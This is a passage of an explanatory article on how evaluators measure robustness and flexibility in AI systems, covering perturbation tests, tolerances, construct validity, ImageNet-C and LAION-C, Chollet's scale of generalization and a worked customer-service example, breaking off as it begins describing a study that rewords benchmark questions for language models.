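# Measuring robustness and flexibility in AI systems: proxies, their validation and their use beside performance scores

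## Why robustness and flexibility cannot be read off a test score

People look for robustness and flexibility in an artificial intelligence (AI) system before they rely on it. Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when conditions change in specified ways but the task stays the same. For example, a program that reads X-rays from an old machine as well as those from a new one is robust to the change of machine. Flexibility is how well a system adapts its behaviour to tasks or rules that nobody prepared it for, as when a program that has only ever played chess learns an unfamiliar board game. Nobody can observe either property directly, so evaluators infer them from behaviour in tests, and most of the difficulty in measuring them lies in that inference.

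### What a test score counts

Evaluators usually test a model, which is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include image classifiers, which give a picture a label such as "dog" or "lorry", and the large language models behind chatbots. Evaluators measure a model's performance on a test set of questions or pictures with known answers, which they keep out of its training data. A benchmark is a test set with a fixed task and scoring method, so that people can compare models on equal terms.

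Many current AI systems are agents, which are systems built around a model that use tools to work toward a goal over many steps, for example by running code or filling in a form on a website. During a test, the model runs in a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The score depends on both the model and the harness, so the same model may do better or worse in another harness.

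Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a concrete performance metric, meaning a directly countable result on a stated task. Completion rate, time and cost are others. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a metric loosely as a mathematical function that turns a system's possible outputs into numbers. For accuracy, the function divides the number of correct outputs by the number of questions, so anyone with the same outputs and answer key will get the same figure.

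Robustness does not fit that definition, because most of the outputs it concerns do not exist and so cannot be counted. They include what a system would do with images from a camera that the hospital has not bought yet, or with a question in a wording that no user has tried. Robustness is therefore a latent property, which evaluators cannot observe directly and must infer from behaviour. Psychologists call such a property a construct, and their examples include intelligence and anxiety. In its place, evaluators compute a proxy, a quantity calculated from observed behaviour that they take to indicate the latent property.

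The usual proxy for robustness comes from a perturbation, a deliberate change to the input, the tools or the environment. To see whether performance holds, evaluators compare the result with the baseline score, which is performance under unchanged conditions. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, models constructs as hidden causes of observed scores and notes that one benchmark may probe more than one construct. For example, a classifier's accuracy on foggy pictures depends partly on how well it handles fog and partly on how well it recognises pictures in any weather.

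A test set is also a sample of questions, and statisticians know how to handle the error this introduces. NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because it depends on which questions the benchmark's makers happened to pick, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. Adding questions reduces this kind of error. For example, a score of 90% on 1,000 randomly drawn pictures has a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level, compared with about 0.2 points on 100,000 pictures.

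But a test set is also a sample of conditions, and adding more questions of the same sort does not broaden the range of conditions tested. Suppose, again for illustration, that an evaluator lists ten kinds of disturbance to a picture, each either absent or present at one of five strengths. That gives 6^10 combinations, about 60 million, and each would need its own set of pictures. The list would still omit any disturbance the evaluator had not thought of. *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (Turri, Dzombak and colleagues, 2022) points out that an AI system may behave as expected on one input and in an unintended way on a similar one, and concludes that testing cannot be exhaustive. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, whereas robustness concerns how the system behaves under less similar conditions.

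### Two classifiers in fog

Two hypothetical image classifiers, A and B, both label 90% of clear pictures correctly. When an evaluator shows them the same scenes in fog, A's accuracy falls to 85% and B's to 50%.

Nobody could have told the two classifiers apart by their scores on clear pictures, and a larger set of clear pictures would not have helped. On a clear day, the outline of a lorry and the fine texture of its surface appear together, so a classifier that relies on outlines can reach the same accuracy as one that relies on texture. The difference matters only when fog removes most of the texture and leaves much of the outline.

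Now suppose that it snows. Classifier A's higher fog score is only weak evidence that it will also do better in snow. Falling snow puts bright flecks in front of an object and breaks up its outline, which classifier A relies on, so its score might drop to 40% while classifier B's holds at 60%. The fog test shows only that A performs better than B in fog of the density tested. Any claim about "bad weather" needs either more tests or an argument that fog and snow affect a classifier in the same way.

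D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found a milder version of this in real classifiers. They trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on the same data and changed only the random seed, a number that sets the starting point of training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, 24 times as large. Copies two standard deviations above and below that average would be nearly ten points apart, and their ordinary scores would not show the difference.

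The researchers also found that a copy's accuracy on one kind of damage correlated only weakly with its accuracy on other kinds and with its ordinary accuracy. Every 95% confidence interval included zero. However, with 50 copies the intervals are too wide to rule out a modest correlation, and the copies differed so little in ordinary accuracy that it could predict little about their robustness. Across models of very different sizes and training data, ordinary accuracy and accuracy on damaged inputs do tend to rise together, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge. A baseline score is therefore some evidence about robustness when one model scores far better than another, but very poor evidence when two models score about the same, which is often when a buyer most needs help.

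In their medical example, ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. When the researchers tested them on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data, the copies' scores varied more than on the standard test set, by a margin that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007). On the four familiar camera types, two of the copies matched closely in how well their stated confidence agreed with how often they were right, but they diverged on the new one. The standard scores would not have helped a clinic with the new camera choose between those two copies.

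D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification. Many different models do equally well on the training data and the ordinary test, and the training procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that, without further assumptions, performance on familiar data is not a reliable way to select a model for changed data, although it notes that other work had suggested otherwise. Both papers predate the current generation of systems, and the 24-fold figure can't be assumed to hold for a chatbot. The reasoning is more likely to apply, since it requires only that two ways of getting the familiar questions right give different answers on unfamiliar ones.

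The same problem is worse for flexibility. Two agents might each complete 80% of the office tasks in a benchmark (another invented figure), one because it has practised on thousands of similar tasks and the other by working out each task from the instructions. Only a task that is new to both could distinguish them. Once developers have seen that task and trained on others like it, success no longer shows that a system can handle something for which nobody prepared it. A foggy picture, by contrast, can remain a useful test of robustness to fog for years.

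### From cheap measures to real use

In June 2021 NIST held a three-day online workshop on how to measure AI, with panellists from universities, companies and government. NIST's *AI Measurement and Evaluation Workshop*, the event's official page, lists a panel on characteristics that are "complex, contextual, and/or abstract", such as trustworthiness and safety. The most useful idea here came from a separate panel on metrics, where Douglas Reynolds, of the US National Security Agency and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, described a range from measures of performance to measures of effectiveness.

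NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary* distinguishes measures of performance from measures of effectiveness. A measure of performance is a number for the core technology. It is cheap and easy to repeat, and it has a well-defined objective. A measure of effectiveness concerns how far the technology helped in its final application. It is expensive and hard to repeat, and its objective is fuzzy. If the fog classifiers were part of a warning system for lorry drivers, the share of foggy pictures labelled correctly would be a measure of performance, which an engineer could recompute overnight. Whether drivers with the system had fewer collisions over a winter would be a measure of effectiveness. Measuring that would take a fleet of lorries and a whole winter, and it would be hard to repeat because conditions differ from one winter to the next.

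Most proxies for robustness, understandably, take relatively little effort to run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) credits automated evaluations with scale and consistency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

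NIST (2025) offers a small piece of evidence on how far results from fixed prompts can differ from those in realistic use. Its pilot, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), tested chatbot applications both with fixed prompts and with people using them realistically. Annotators' judgements of the conversations went into scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores for more risk. A travel planner scored 0.72 on the fixed prompts and 3.06 in realistic use, while a meal planner scored 6.30 and 3.56. The exact figures are uncertain because the fixed sets were tiny (five prompts for travel, eight for meals). But an evaluator with only the fixed-prompt scores would have underestimated the travel planner's risk in realistic use and overestimated the meal planner's. Adding the same correction to both scores would have made one of them less accurate.

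Ben Carterette of Spotify discussed this gap in the workshop's panel on abstract concepts. He was trying to measure delight. Listeners often ignore the thumbs-up button, and not skipping a song is only indirect evidence that they enjoyed it. What delights people also varies with culture and mood. Carterette argued that measures are often distant proxies for what evaluators care about, and that evaluators should try to model their uncertainty about that distance instead of tightening the measure. He wanted less emphasis on tight experimental control and statistical conclusions, and more on whether results generalise. He accepted that showing the extra uncertainty may make it impossible to name the winner of a leaderboard.

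In the fog example, tightening the measure would mean collecting ten times as many foggy pictures, until the 85% was accurate to a fraction of a point. Modelling the gap would mean estimating how accuracy on foggy pictures relates to missed hazards on real roads, and reporting a range. The range would be wide, but it would address what the fleet's owner wants to know. Turri and colleagues describe what can happen when a company pursues the proxy alone. By their account, Facebook used time on the platform and the number of posts that users interacted with as proxies for social connection, and its algorithm learned to show people posts that upset or angered them. Measuring time on the platform more precisely would not have revealed this problem.

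Carterette was stating a position, and the workshop summary describes no worked model to go with it. When someone asked how often Spotify's offline evaluations carried over to live use, he said it varied. An evaluator also needs at least some observations of real use to model how an easily obtained score relates to it, so his proposal makes the measures that are harder to collect more necessary, if perhaps in smaller amounts. The proposal also fits with advice from Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who told another panel that many somewhat reliable tests are better than a few very reliable ones. That seems right for robustness, since the larger danger is usually a condition that nobody tested.

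Judging whether a system is robust or flexible takes several steps. Evaluators define the property, choose a proxy and run the test. They then separate the result from ordinary performance and check whether the proxy tracks the property (construct validity). After that, they consider the result beside accuracy, time and cost, or combine them all into a composite score, and decide. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing such assessments, starts a step earlier, with what the organisation wants to find out.

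## Defining robustness and flexibility precisely enough to test

Classifier A's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% in fog. It counts as robust if the evaluator accepts a drop of up to ten percentage points, but not if the limit is three. An evaluator has to make several choices like this before running a test, and two people who choose differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

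### What a definition of robustness must fix

A testable definition of robustness has four parts. It names the behaviour that should stay stable, such as the share of pictures labelled correctly, and the kind of change it should withstand, such as fog. It also sets a range for the change, perhaps fog with visibility down to 100 metres, and a tolerance, which is the largest shift in behaviour that still counts as stable.

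These parts fit into one formula. Let T be the behaviour under baseline conditions and T_m the behaviour after a change m. If D is the range of allowed changes, d a measure of how far two behaviours differ and α the tolerance, the system is robust when

d(T, T_m) ≤ α for every m in D.

For classifier A, d is five percentage points at the one density of fog in the test. The words "for every" make the definition strict, because the claim is false if accuracy falls too far at even one density, however rarely such fog occurs. An average over the whole range supports only a weaker claim, because good results in thin fog can offset bad ones in thick fog. The formula also gives only a yes or a no, so evaluators who want to know how robust a system is can report d itself.

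The range needs limits because every system fails somewhere. In thick enough fog, a photograph shows nothing to label.

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, drew on 74 publications to work out what a robustness audit should cover. They say a claim must also name the object of the test, because a result for a model may not hold for the system around it, with its harness and outside services. They allow the tolerance to be a minimum level of performance or a maximum change, and these can lead to different results. Suppose the minimum is 80% and the largest allowed drop is ten points. A classifier that falls from 95% to 82% meets the minimum but exceeds the allowed drop, while one that falls from 78% to 77% stays within the allowed drop but misses the minimum.

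Choosing the tolerance may be the hardest part. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures of whether AI systems live up to ethical principles and found that many came with no guidance on setting a meaningful threshold. Most of those measures concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, so the finding is only suggestive for robustness. No formula can supply the threshold for either ethical measures or robustness. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the tests, metrics and thresholds all have to suit the conditions in which a system will operate. The European Union's AI Act requires "an appropriate level" of robustness from high-risk systems, which leaves much of that choice open.

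### The same model under two definitions

The result can depend on which behaviour is measured, even when everything else stays fixed. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put long passages of meaningless made-up words in front of benchmark questions and checked whether language models still answered correctly. They estimated a model's chance of answering each question correctly from 20 answers without the extra text and 20 with it, two for each of ten passages.

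On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 78.0% correctly without the extra text, and adding the text changed its accuracy by 0.0 points because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Among the tenth of questions that the extra text harmed most, the model's chance of answering correctly fell by an average of 19.7 points.

Let Δ_i be the change in the chance of a correct answer to question i. The change in accuracy is the average of Δ_i over all the questions, so rises and falls cancel. Zhang and colleagues also averaged the absolute values |Δ_i|, which cannot cancel, and called the result instability. If the chance of a correct answer on a two-question test falls from 90% to 60% for one question and rises from 40% to 70% for the other, the change in accuracy is zero and the instability is 30 points. For GPT-4.1, the instability was 4.3 points.

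Suppose one definition of robustness allows overall accuracy to change by up to one point, and another allows the worst-hit tenth of questions to lose up to ten points on average (both limits are invented). GPT-4.1 would then meet the first definition and fail the second. Someone using the model to sort thousands of survey responses might reasonably care only about overall accuracy, but a nurse asking about one drug dose isn't helped by the model's improvement on a different question.

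The 19.7 points are an estimate, because with 20 answers per question some apparent changes are due to chance, and selecting the worst tenth exaggerates their size. Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect from the answers without extra text and subtracted it, but they don't claim that the remainder is free of bias. They also ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and found that more reasoning partly reduced the instability. The 19.7 points may therefore overstate the instability a user of a reasoning model would see, although the accuracy figure would still be a poor guide to individual questions.

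*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) notes that users of language models generally assume irrelevant text will not affect the output, and that researchers rarely test this directly. In its tests of gender inference, even a minimal amount of uninformative text affected every model's predictions.

### Chollet's spectrum of generalization

All of this concerns a system that keeps doing the same task. To define flexibility, an evaluator also has to say what counts as a new task and to whom it is new. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) places robustness and flexibility on a single scale of generalization. He informally describes generalization as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from earlier ones.

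| Degree of generalization | What the system can handle | Chollet's example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Situations with no uncertainty | A tic-tac-toe program that works through every possibility |
| Local, or "robustness" | New cases of a known task, after training on many similar cases | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in pictures it has not seen |
| Broad, or "flexibility" | A broad category of related tasks and environments, without further human help | A robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered |
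| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Humans |

Local generalization deals with what Chollet calls known unknowns. The classifier's developer does not know which image will come next, but knows that it will show a cat or a dog and be a certain size. Broad generalization deals with unknown unknowns across a group of related tasks, including situations the developer could not have foreseen, such as a kitchen with a coffee machine designed after the robot left the factory. In extreme generalization, even the range of tasks is unknown. Chollet calls the version that covers the tasks within human experience "generality". He mentions a further step, universality, which would cover any task that could be tackled in our universe, but does not consider it a reasonable goal for AI.

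In 2019 he thought that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalization. That judgement predates today's language models, but the definitions do not depend on it.

Chollet also separates what is new to a system from what is new to its developer. In system-centric generalization, the system handles a situation it has not encountered before. Developer-aware generalization requires that the developer has not encountered it either. For example, a programmer might read 500 customer complaints and write a rule for each kind. The next complaint about a late parcel is new to the program, but the programmer anticipated it and so deserves most of the credit for the right answer.

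This distinction matters for flexibility because practice on similar tasks can produce the same score as adaptation, as with the two office agents. Chollet therefore objects to benchmarks that combine many tasks known to developers in advance. If flexibility means handling what nobody prepared the system for, only the developer-aware sense fits. That sense is harder to check, because an outsider seldom knows what a developer anticipated, and a language model's training data may be too large for even its developer to know everything in it.

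Chollet adds that an ability, unlike a score on a particular test, is an abstract construct. A longer list of tasks therefore gives more evidence about flexibility but still doesn't measure it directly. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

His use of "robustness" includes ordinary success on fresh examples, which makes it wider than stability under perturbation. In that sense, the 50 classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained were about equally robust, despite their diverging scores on pixelated photographs. But his use is also narrower, because it covers only perturbations that someone anticipated. If nobody expected pixelation, handling it is closer to his broad generalization, even though the task is still labelling pictures.

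The perturbation sense is easier to test than Chollet's scale because it depends on whether the task stayed the same, not on whether anyone foresaw the change. An evaluator can usually check whether a damaged picture still shows a lorry, but can seldom check which changes a developer foresaw.

### Changes that matter and changes that don't

A robust system behaves the same way when nothing relevant has changed, and a flexible system changes its behaviour when something relevant has. A system can meet both requirements because they apply to different changes, but it can also meet one in a way that makes it fail the other. For example, a system that never changes its behaviour is robust but not flexible.

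*Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) builds test questions of both kinds from "What is the official language of France?" The rewording "Which language holds official status in France?" should get the same answer, while "What is the national currency of France?" should get a different one. The currency question changes only two words of the original and the harmless rewording changes most of the sentence, so counting altered words would be a poor way to decide which changes matter.

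Researchers studying image classifiers ran into the same difficulty. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) found that neural networks were too sensitive to changes irrelevant to the task and also ignored many relevant ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) then showed how a badly chosen range of changes can make a classifier that ignores relevant ones appear robust. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, but excessively stable classifiers still labelled it a 3.

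Tramèr and colleagues also examined a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of the test images, the classifier was certain to keep its correct label if no pixel changed by more than 0.4, on a scale where black and white are one unit apart. They then altered images by hand within that limit, trying to make people see a different digit. They succeeded with 88% of the images, and the classifier agreed with the human labellers on only 12%. The guarantee was sound, but it covered changes that turned one digit into another.

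The 12% figure doesn't measure how often such images turn up in ordinary use, since the researchers made them to expose the fault. They used small pictures of digits because no other image task yet had classifiers with strong guarantees of this sort. More generally, they proved that constructing a distance measure that always places same-label images closer together than different-label ones is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Evaluators therefore can't expect to identify harmless changes with a simple formula, and for many tests people will have to check the altered items.

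One remedy is to score the two requirements separately. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for models that rate how well a caption fits a picture. Its invariance error is the average difference in rating between a caption and its paraphrase, so lower is better. Its positive rate is the share of cases in which the true caption outscores a version with an altered object, colour or number, so higher is better. A model that gave every caption the same rating would have a perfect invariance error of zero, but its positive rate would also be zero because the true caption would never outscore the altered one.

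### A customer-service assistant that ignores every change

Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days and uses an AI assistant to answer customers. A customer who bought a kettle 20 days ago asks to return it, and the correct decision is yes. An evaluator writes 100 variations on this message. In 80 of them, the customer misspells "kettle", sounds annoyed or mentions a holiday, none of which affects the decision. In the other 20, the correct decision becomes no, for instance because the customer bought the kettle 40 days ago.

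In an invented example, an evaluator tests two assistants on 80 irrelevant changes, where the decision should stay the same, and 20 relevant ones, where it should change. The first assistant says yes to everyone, so it is right in all 80 of the first cases and wrong in all 20 of the others. It would score as perfectly robust on a test made only of irrelevant changes. The second assistant reads the messages and makes mistakes of both kinds, deciding correctly in 64 of the 80 cases and 16 of the 20. When the evaluator pools the results, both assistants score 80 out of 100, although the first ignores what the customers wrote. With 20 irrelevant changes and 80 relevant ones, the first would score 20% and the second would still score 80%.

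The choice of behaviour in the definition also matters. An annoyed customer may deserve an apology that a cheerful one does not need, so the wording of the reply can change while the decision stays the same. If the evaluator compared whole replies instead of decisions, an assistant that apologised only when appropriate would look unstable.

Getting the 40-day case right still isn't evidence of flexibility, because developers of a returns assistant know that purchase dates vary and will have prepared it to compare them with the limit. Suppose instead that the manufacturer recalls the kettle as a fire risk. Under the recall notice, the shop must refund every buyer, whatever the purchase date, and must not let anyone post the kettle back. If nobody prepared the assistant for recalls, it has to work out from the notice that the 30-day rule no longer applies and that its usual instructions for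 posting a parcel are now dangerous. An assistant that ignores every change would keep giving those instructions, so the same fault that gave it a perfect score for robustness also makes it wholly inflexible.

### From a concept to an instrument

An evaluator still has to turn such a definition into a test. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a social-science measurement problem, and they adapt a scheme that social scientists use for contested ideas such as democracy. The scheme starts from a background concept, meaning everything people might have in mind when they use a word. Researchers narrow this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition that links the word to things someone can observe. They then use the definition to build an instrument, which includes the procedures, annotators and scoring rules, and apply it to data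 to produce the measurements.

For the shop, the background concept might be a manager's wish for an assistant that "copes with the way people really write". A systematized version could say that the decision on a return must stay correct when a message contains up to three spelling mistakes, changes tone or adds unrelated personal details. The quantity of interest might be the share of original messages for which every reworded version gets the right decision. The instrument could then consist of 200 past messages with five rewordings each, a member of staff to confirm that the correct decision has not changed, and a program that extracts the decision from each reply. A result of 91% would be the measurement. (The numbers are again invented.)

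Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. Both define a stereotype only broadly, so the online workers who helped build them had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalization about a group counts as one. A robustness test has the same gap if someone adds noise to a set of questions and calls the score "robustness" without saying why noise of that kind and strength should not change the answers.

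Writing the definition down separately also shows whether people disagree about the concept or the instrument. Whether to judge GPT-4.1 by its overall accuracy or by its accuracy on the worst-hit questions is a conceptual dispute, so more samples would not settle it. They could settle a dispute about the instrument, such as whether 20 answers per question are enough. The shop's call-centre staff can contribute to the conceptual dispute without reading any code. They might point out that many customers switch languages halfway through a message, which the definition doesn't cover.

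*Position* argues from worked examples and does not compare evaluations made with and without the scheme, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The paper concedes that getting people to adopt the scheme will take a lot of work. For a single robustness test, the extra work can be as little as writing a page of text, which seems small compared with running thousands of questions and then arguing over what the result means.

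Evaluators rarely complete the steps in a single pass, and may need to revise the definition after trying out the instrument. For example, if someone rewords "I bought it 29 days ago" as "I bought it about a month ago", the correct decision is no longer clear, so the list of permitted changes has to exclude vague dates.

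## Measuring robustness by changing the inputs and conditions

Once the shop has listed the changes its returns assistant should withstand, someone has to make those changes and count the assistant's mistakes. The basic steps are the same for a chatbot, an image classifier or an agent, but the conclusion can depend on which perturbations are chosen and how the results are summarised.

### The procedure, step by step

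For typing errors in messages to the returns assistant, the procedure might go like this (the numbers are invented):

1. Record the baseline score. The assistant decides correctly on 184 of 200 past messages, which is 92%.
2. Choose the kinds and strengths of perturbation. The evaluator's program puts one, three or six typing errors into each message.
3. Check that the right answer has not changed. A member of staff finds ten messages in which an error has turned "20 days" into "40 days". The evaluator drops these and recalculates the baseline on the other 190 messages, where the assistant got 175 right, still 92%.
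4. Run the system again on the altered messages, with the same harness and settings.
5. Summarise the results. Accuracy is 91% with one error per message, 88% with three and 71% with six.

Both runs have to use the same messages, because otherwise a lower score might only mean that the second batch was harder. It also helps to run the baseline twice, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. If the baseline score changes by two points between those runs, a two-point drop after a perturbation is weak evidence that the perturbation had an effect.

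MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), in guidance for the US Department of Defense, recommends plotting a robustness curve, which shows performance against the size of the perturbation. The guidance favours a model whose performance declines gradually, even if another model does slightly better on unaltered data. If the shop needs 85% accuracy, the curve shows that its assistant can tolerate three errors but not six. The average of the three results, 83%, would not show this. Evaluators can also report the drop as a difference or a ratio, or compare the perturbed score with the score the baseline predicts (effective robustness).

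Plotting a curve requires a measure of how large each change is, such as the angle by which a picture is rotated. Rewording has no such natural scale, as the questions about France's language and currency showed, so evaluators usually test a set of rewordings and report the results together.

Evaluators can also choose whether to alter the data or the conditions in which it is collected. To test a speech recogniser, they can add noise to a recording or have a person repeat the phrase in a noisy room. MIT Lincoln Laboratory notes that altering the data is usually cheaper but may be hard to relate to real conditions, and recommends also altering the conditions themselves where possible. For instance, people tend to raise their voices in a noisy room, which adding noise to a quiet recording does not reproduce.

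### Changing pictures, words, tools and formats

The same steps apply to very different perturbations, but each kind can alter the task by accident in its own way.

| What changes | Example | How to vary the strength | How the right answer could change by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Fog over a photograph of a lorry | Density of the fog | The fog hides the lorry completely |
| Wording | "Can I send this back?" instead of "I want to return this" | Freer rewordings | The new message leaves out the purchase date |
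| Tool | The order database returns an error | Share of calls that fail | Every call fails, so nobody could look up the order |
| Data format | "20 March 2026" instead of "2026-03-20" | Number of fields altered | "03/04/2026" could mean 3 April or 4 March |

Tool faults are easy to produce because an agent's calls pass through the harness, which can return an error instead of the real result in, say, one call out of ten. A robust agent tries again or finds the information elsewhere. If the fault lasts for the whole test, though, the agent can't confirm the purchase date and should tell the customer so. The evaluator then needs a different answer key, because otherwise an agent that made up a date might outscore one that admitted it couldn't find any.

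Existing metrics for agents do not always allow for sensible responses to a fault. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys ways of evaluating agents and lists robustness as one component of how an agent deals with its environment. One of the tool-use tests it describes, MultiCAT-Bench, counts a response as correct if the agent calls the right tools with the right parameters, or makes no call when none is necessary. This rule is reasonable when every tool works, but if a database fails, an agent that sensibly switches to a second one would no longer match the answer key.

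Changing the data format causes a similar problem. If the shop renames the field "purchase_date" to "sold_on", a person reading the record will hardly notice, but an agent that relies on the old name may fail. The evaluator also has to put the new name in the answer key, or the test will penalise agents that adapted correctly. Researchers at Princeton University have tested agents with both tool faults and format changes, but most published work on perturbations concerns images and wording.

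### ImageNet-C

The best-known test of this type is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories of object. They wrote programs that damage a picture in 15 ways:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which resemble the speckle of a poor sensor or faulty transmission
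- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
- digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every photograph appears in 75 damaged versions, or 3.75 million pictures in all.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, and a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s,c) is the classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(s,c) is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

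CE(c) = [E(1,c) + E(2,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + A(2,c) + … + A(5,c)].

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values of CE(c), expressed as a percentage. As an example with invented figures, suppose AlexNet's error rates for fog at the five severities are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% (a total of 350), and another classifier's are 30%, 35%, 40%, 50% and 55% (a total of 210). The other classifier's corruption error for fog is then 210/350, or 60%.

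AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition. The newer ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, meaning that, averaged over the corruptions, its error rate was about three-quarters of AlexNet's. Its scores for individual corruptions ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur. On undamaged pictures, ResNet-50's error rate was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, a larger relative improvement than on the damaged ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also used a version of the measure that subtracts the error rate on undamaged pictures, and concluded from it that robustness itself had hardly changed between the two networks.

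ImageNet-P contains sequences in which a picture changes very slightly over more than 30 frames, for example by sliding one pixel at a time. The main metric is how often the predicted label changes from one frame to the next. This saves labeling work because it doesn't require correct labels, but a classifier that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

### Who chooses the perturbations, and how a test wears out

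Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the real world, but the mCE weights all 15 equally. Some corruptions are irrelevant to a given use, as snow is to an indoor warehouse camera, and frosted glass is surely less common than poor light. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) criticised ImageNet-C for including three kinds of noise and four of blur but no occlusion (objects partly hidden from view), translation or rotation. Noise and blur therefore account for nearly half of the score.

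One remedy is to ask people who know the conditions of use. Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, tested the software that finds screws for a robot at the Danish Technological Institute. They discussed with their industrial partners how large a discoloured patch on the image could be and how far its colour could shift, and kept these limits fixed for every model and method. This protects against adjusting the limits after seeing the results. The partners still have an interest in the outcome, which is one reason to have an independent evaluator.

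A perturbation can also become a weaker test of robustness if classifiers have trained on it. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train classifiers on the ImageNet-C corruptions, and to say so if they did. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) notes that classifiers trained on them can overfit to particular types of corruption, and describes a later test set with ten new types. But developers now train many classifiers on pictures from the web, which include blurred, foggy and badly compressed photographs.

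In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C no longer shows how classifiers trained on web images handle unfamiliar damage. They designed six distortions that are rare even on the web, including one that rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures and one that covers it with stickers. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, ImageNet-C scored about 40 against a large web collection, and LAION-C scored about 70.

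Their results also show a ceiling effect, where a test becomes too easy to separate systems. Scores on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C had levelled off across the strongest models, while scores on LAION-C still varied widely. For nine models trained on web data, the standard deviation of scores was about 27 percentage points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on other common tests of unfamiliar images. A test that is too hard also fails to separate models, because they all guess, so Li and colleagues set five levels for each distortion, from nearly trivial to so severe that either people or a standard classifier could only guess.

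A drawback of LAION-C is that no camera will ever produce mosaics like the ones it contains. A good score on it is some evidence that a classifier can classify strange images in general, but a haulage firm that wants to know how the classifier performs in fog should still test it on foggy images. The firm does not need to worry much about whether the classifier was trained on fog, as long as the fog on the road is similar.

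Severe damage can also remove the information needed to label a picture. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the fifth severity level of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object, while *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) follows earlier work and uses only that level. Both could report accuracy "on ImageNet-C", but the figures would not be comparable. Checking whether people can still label the pictures helps, but it isn't decisive. When Li and colleagues showed 19 people distorted pictures for 2.5 seconds each, the best models matched or beat the best person, so some pictures that people get wrong must still contain enough information for the right label.

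### Rewording questions for language models

The wording of a prompt is the obvious thing to vary when testing a language model, since two people seldom ask for the same thing in the same words. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) took about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write five rewordings of each. They gave the originals and the rewordings to 34 language models, leaving the answer options and their order unchanged.

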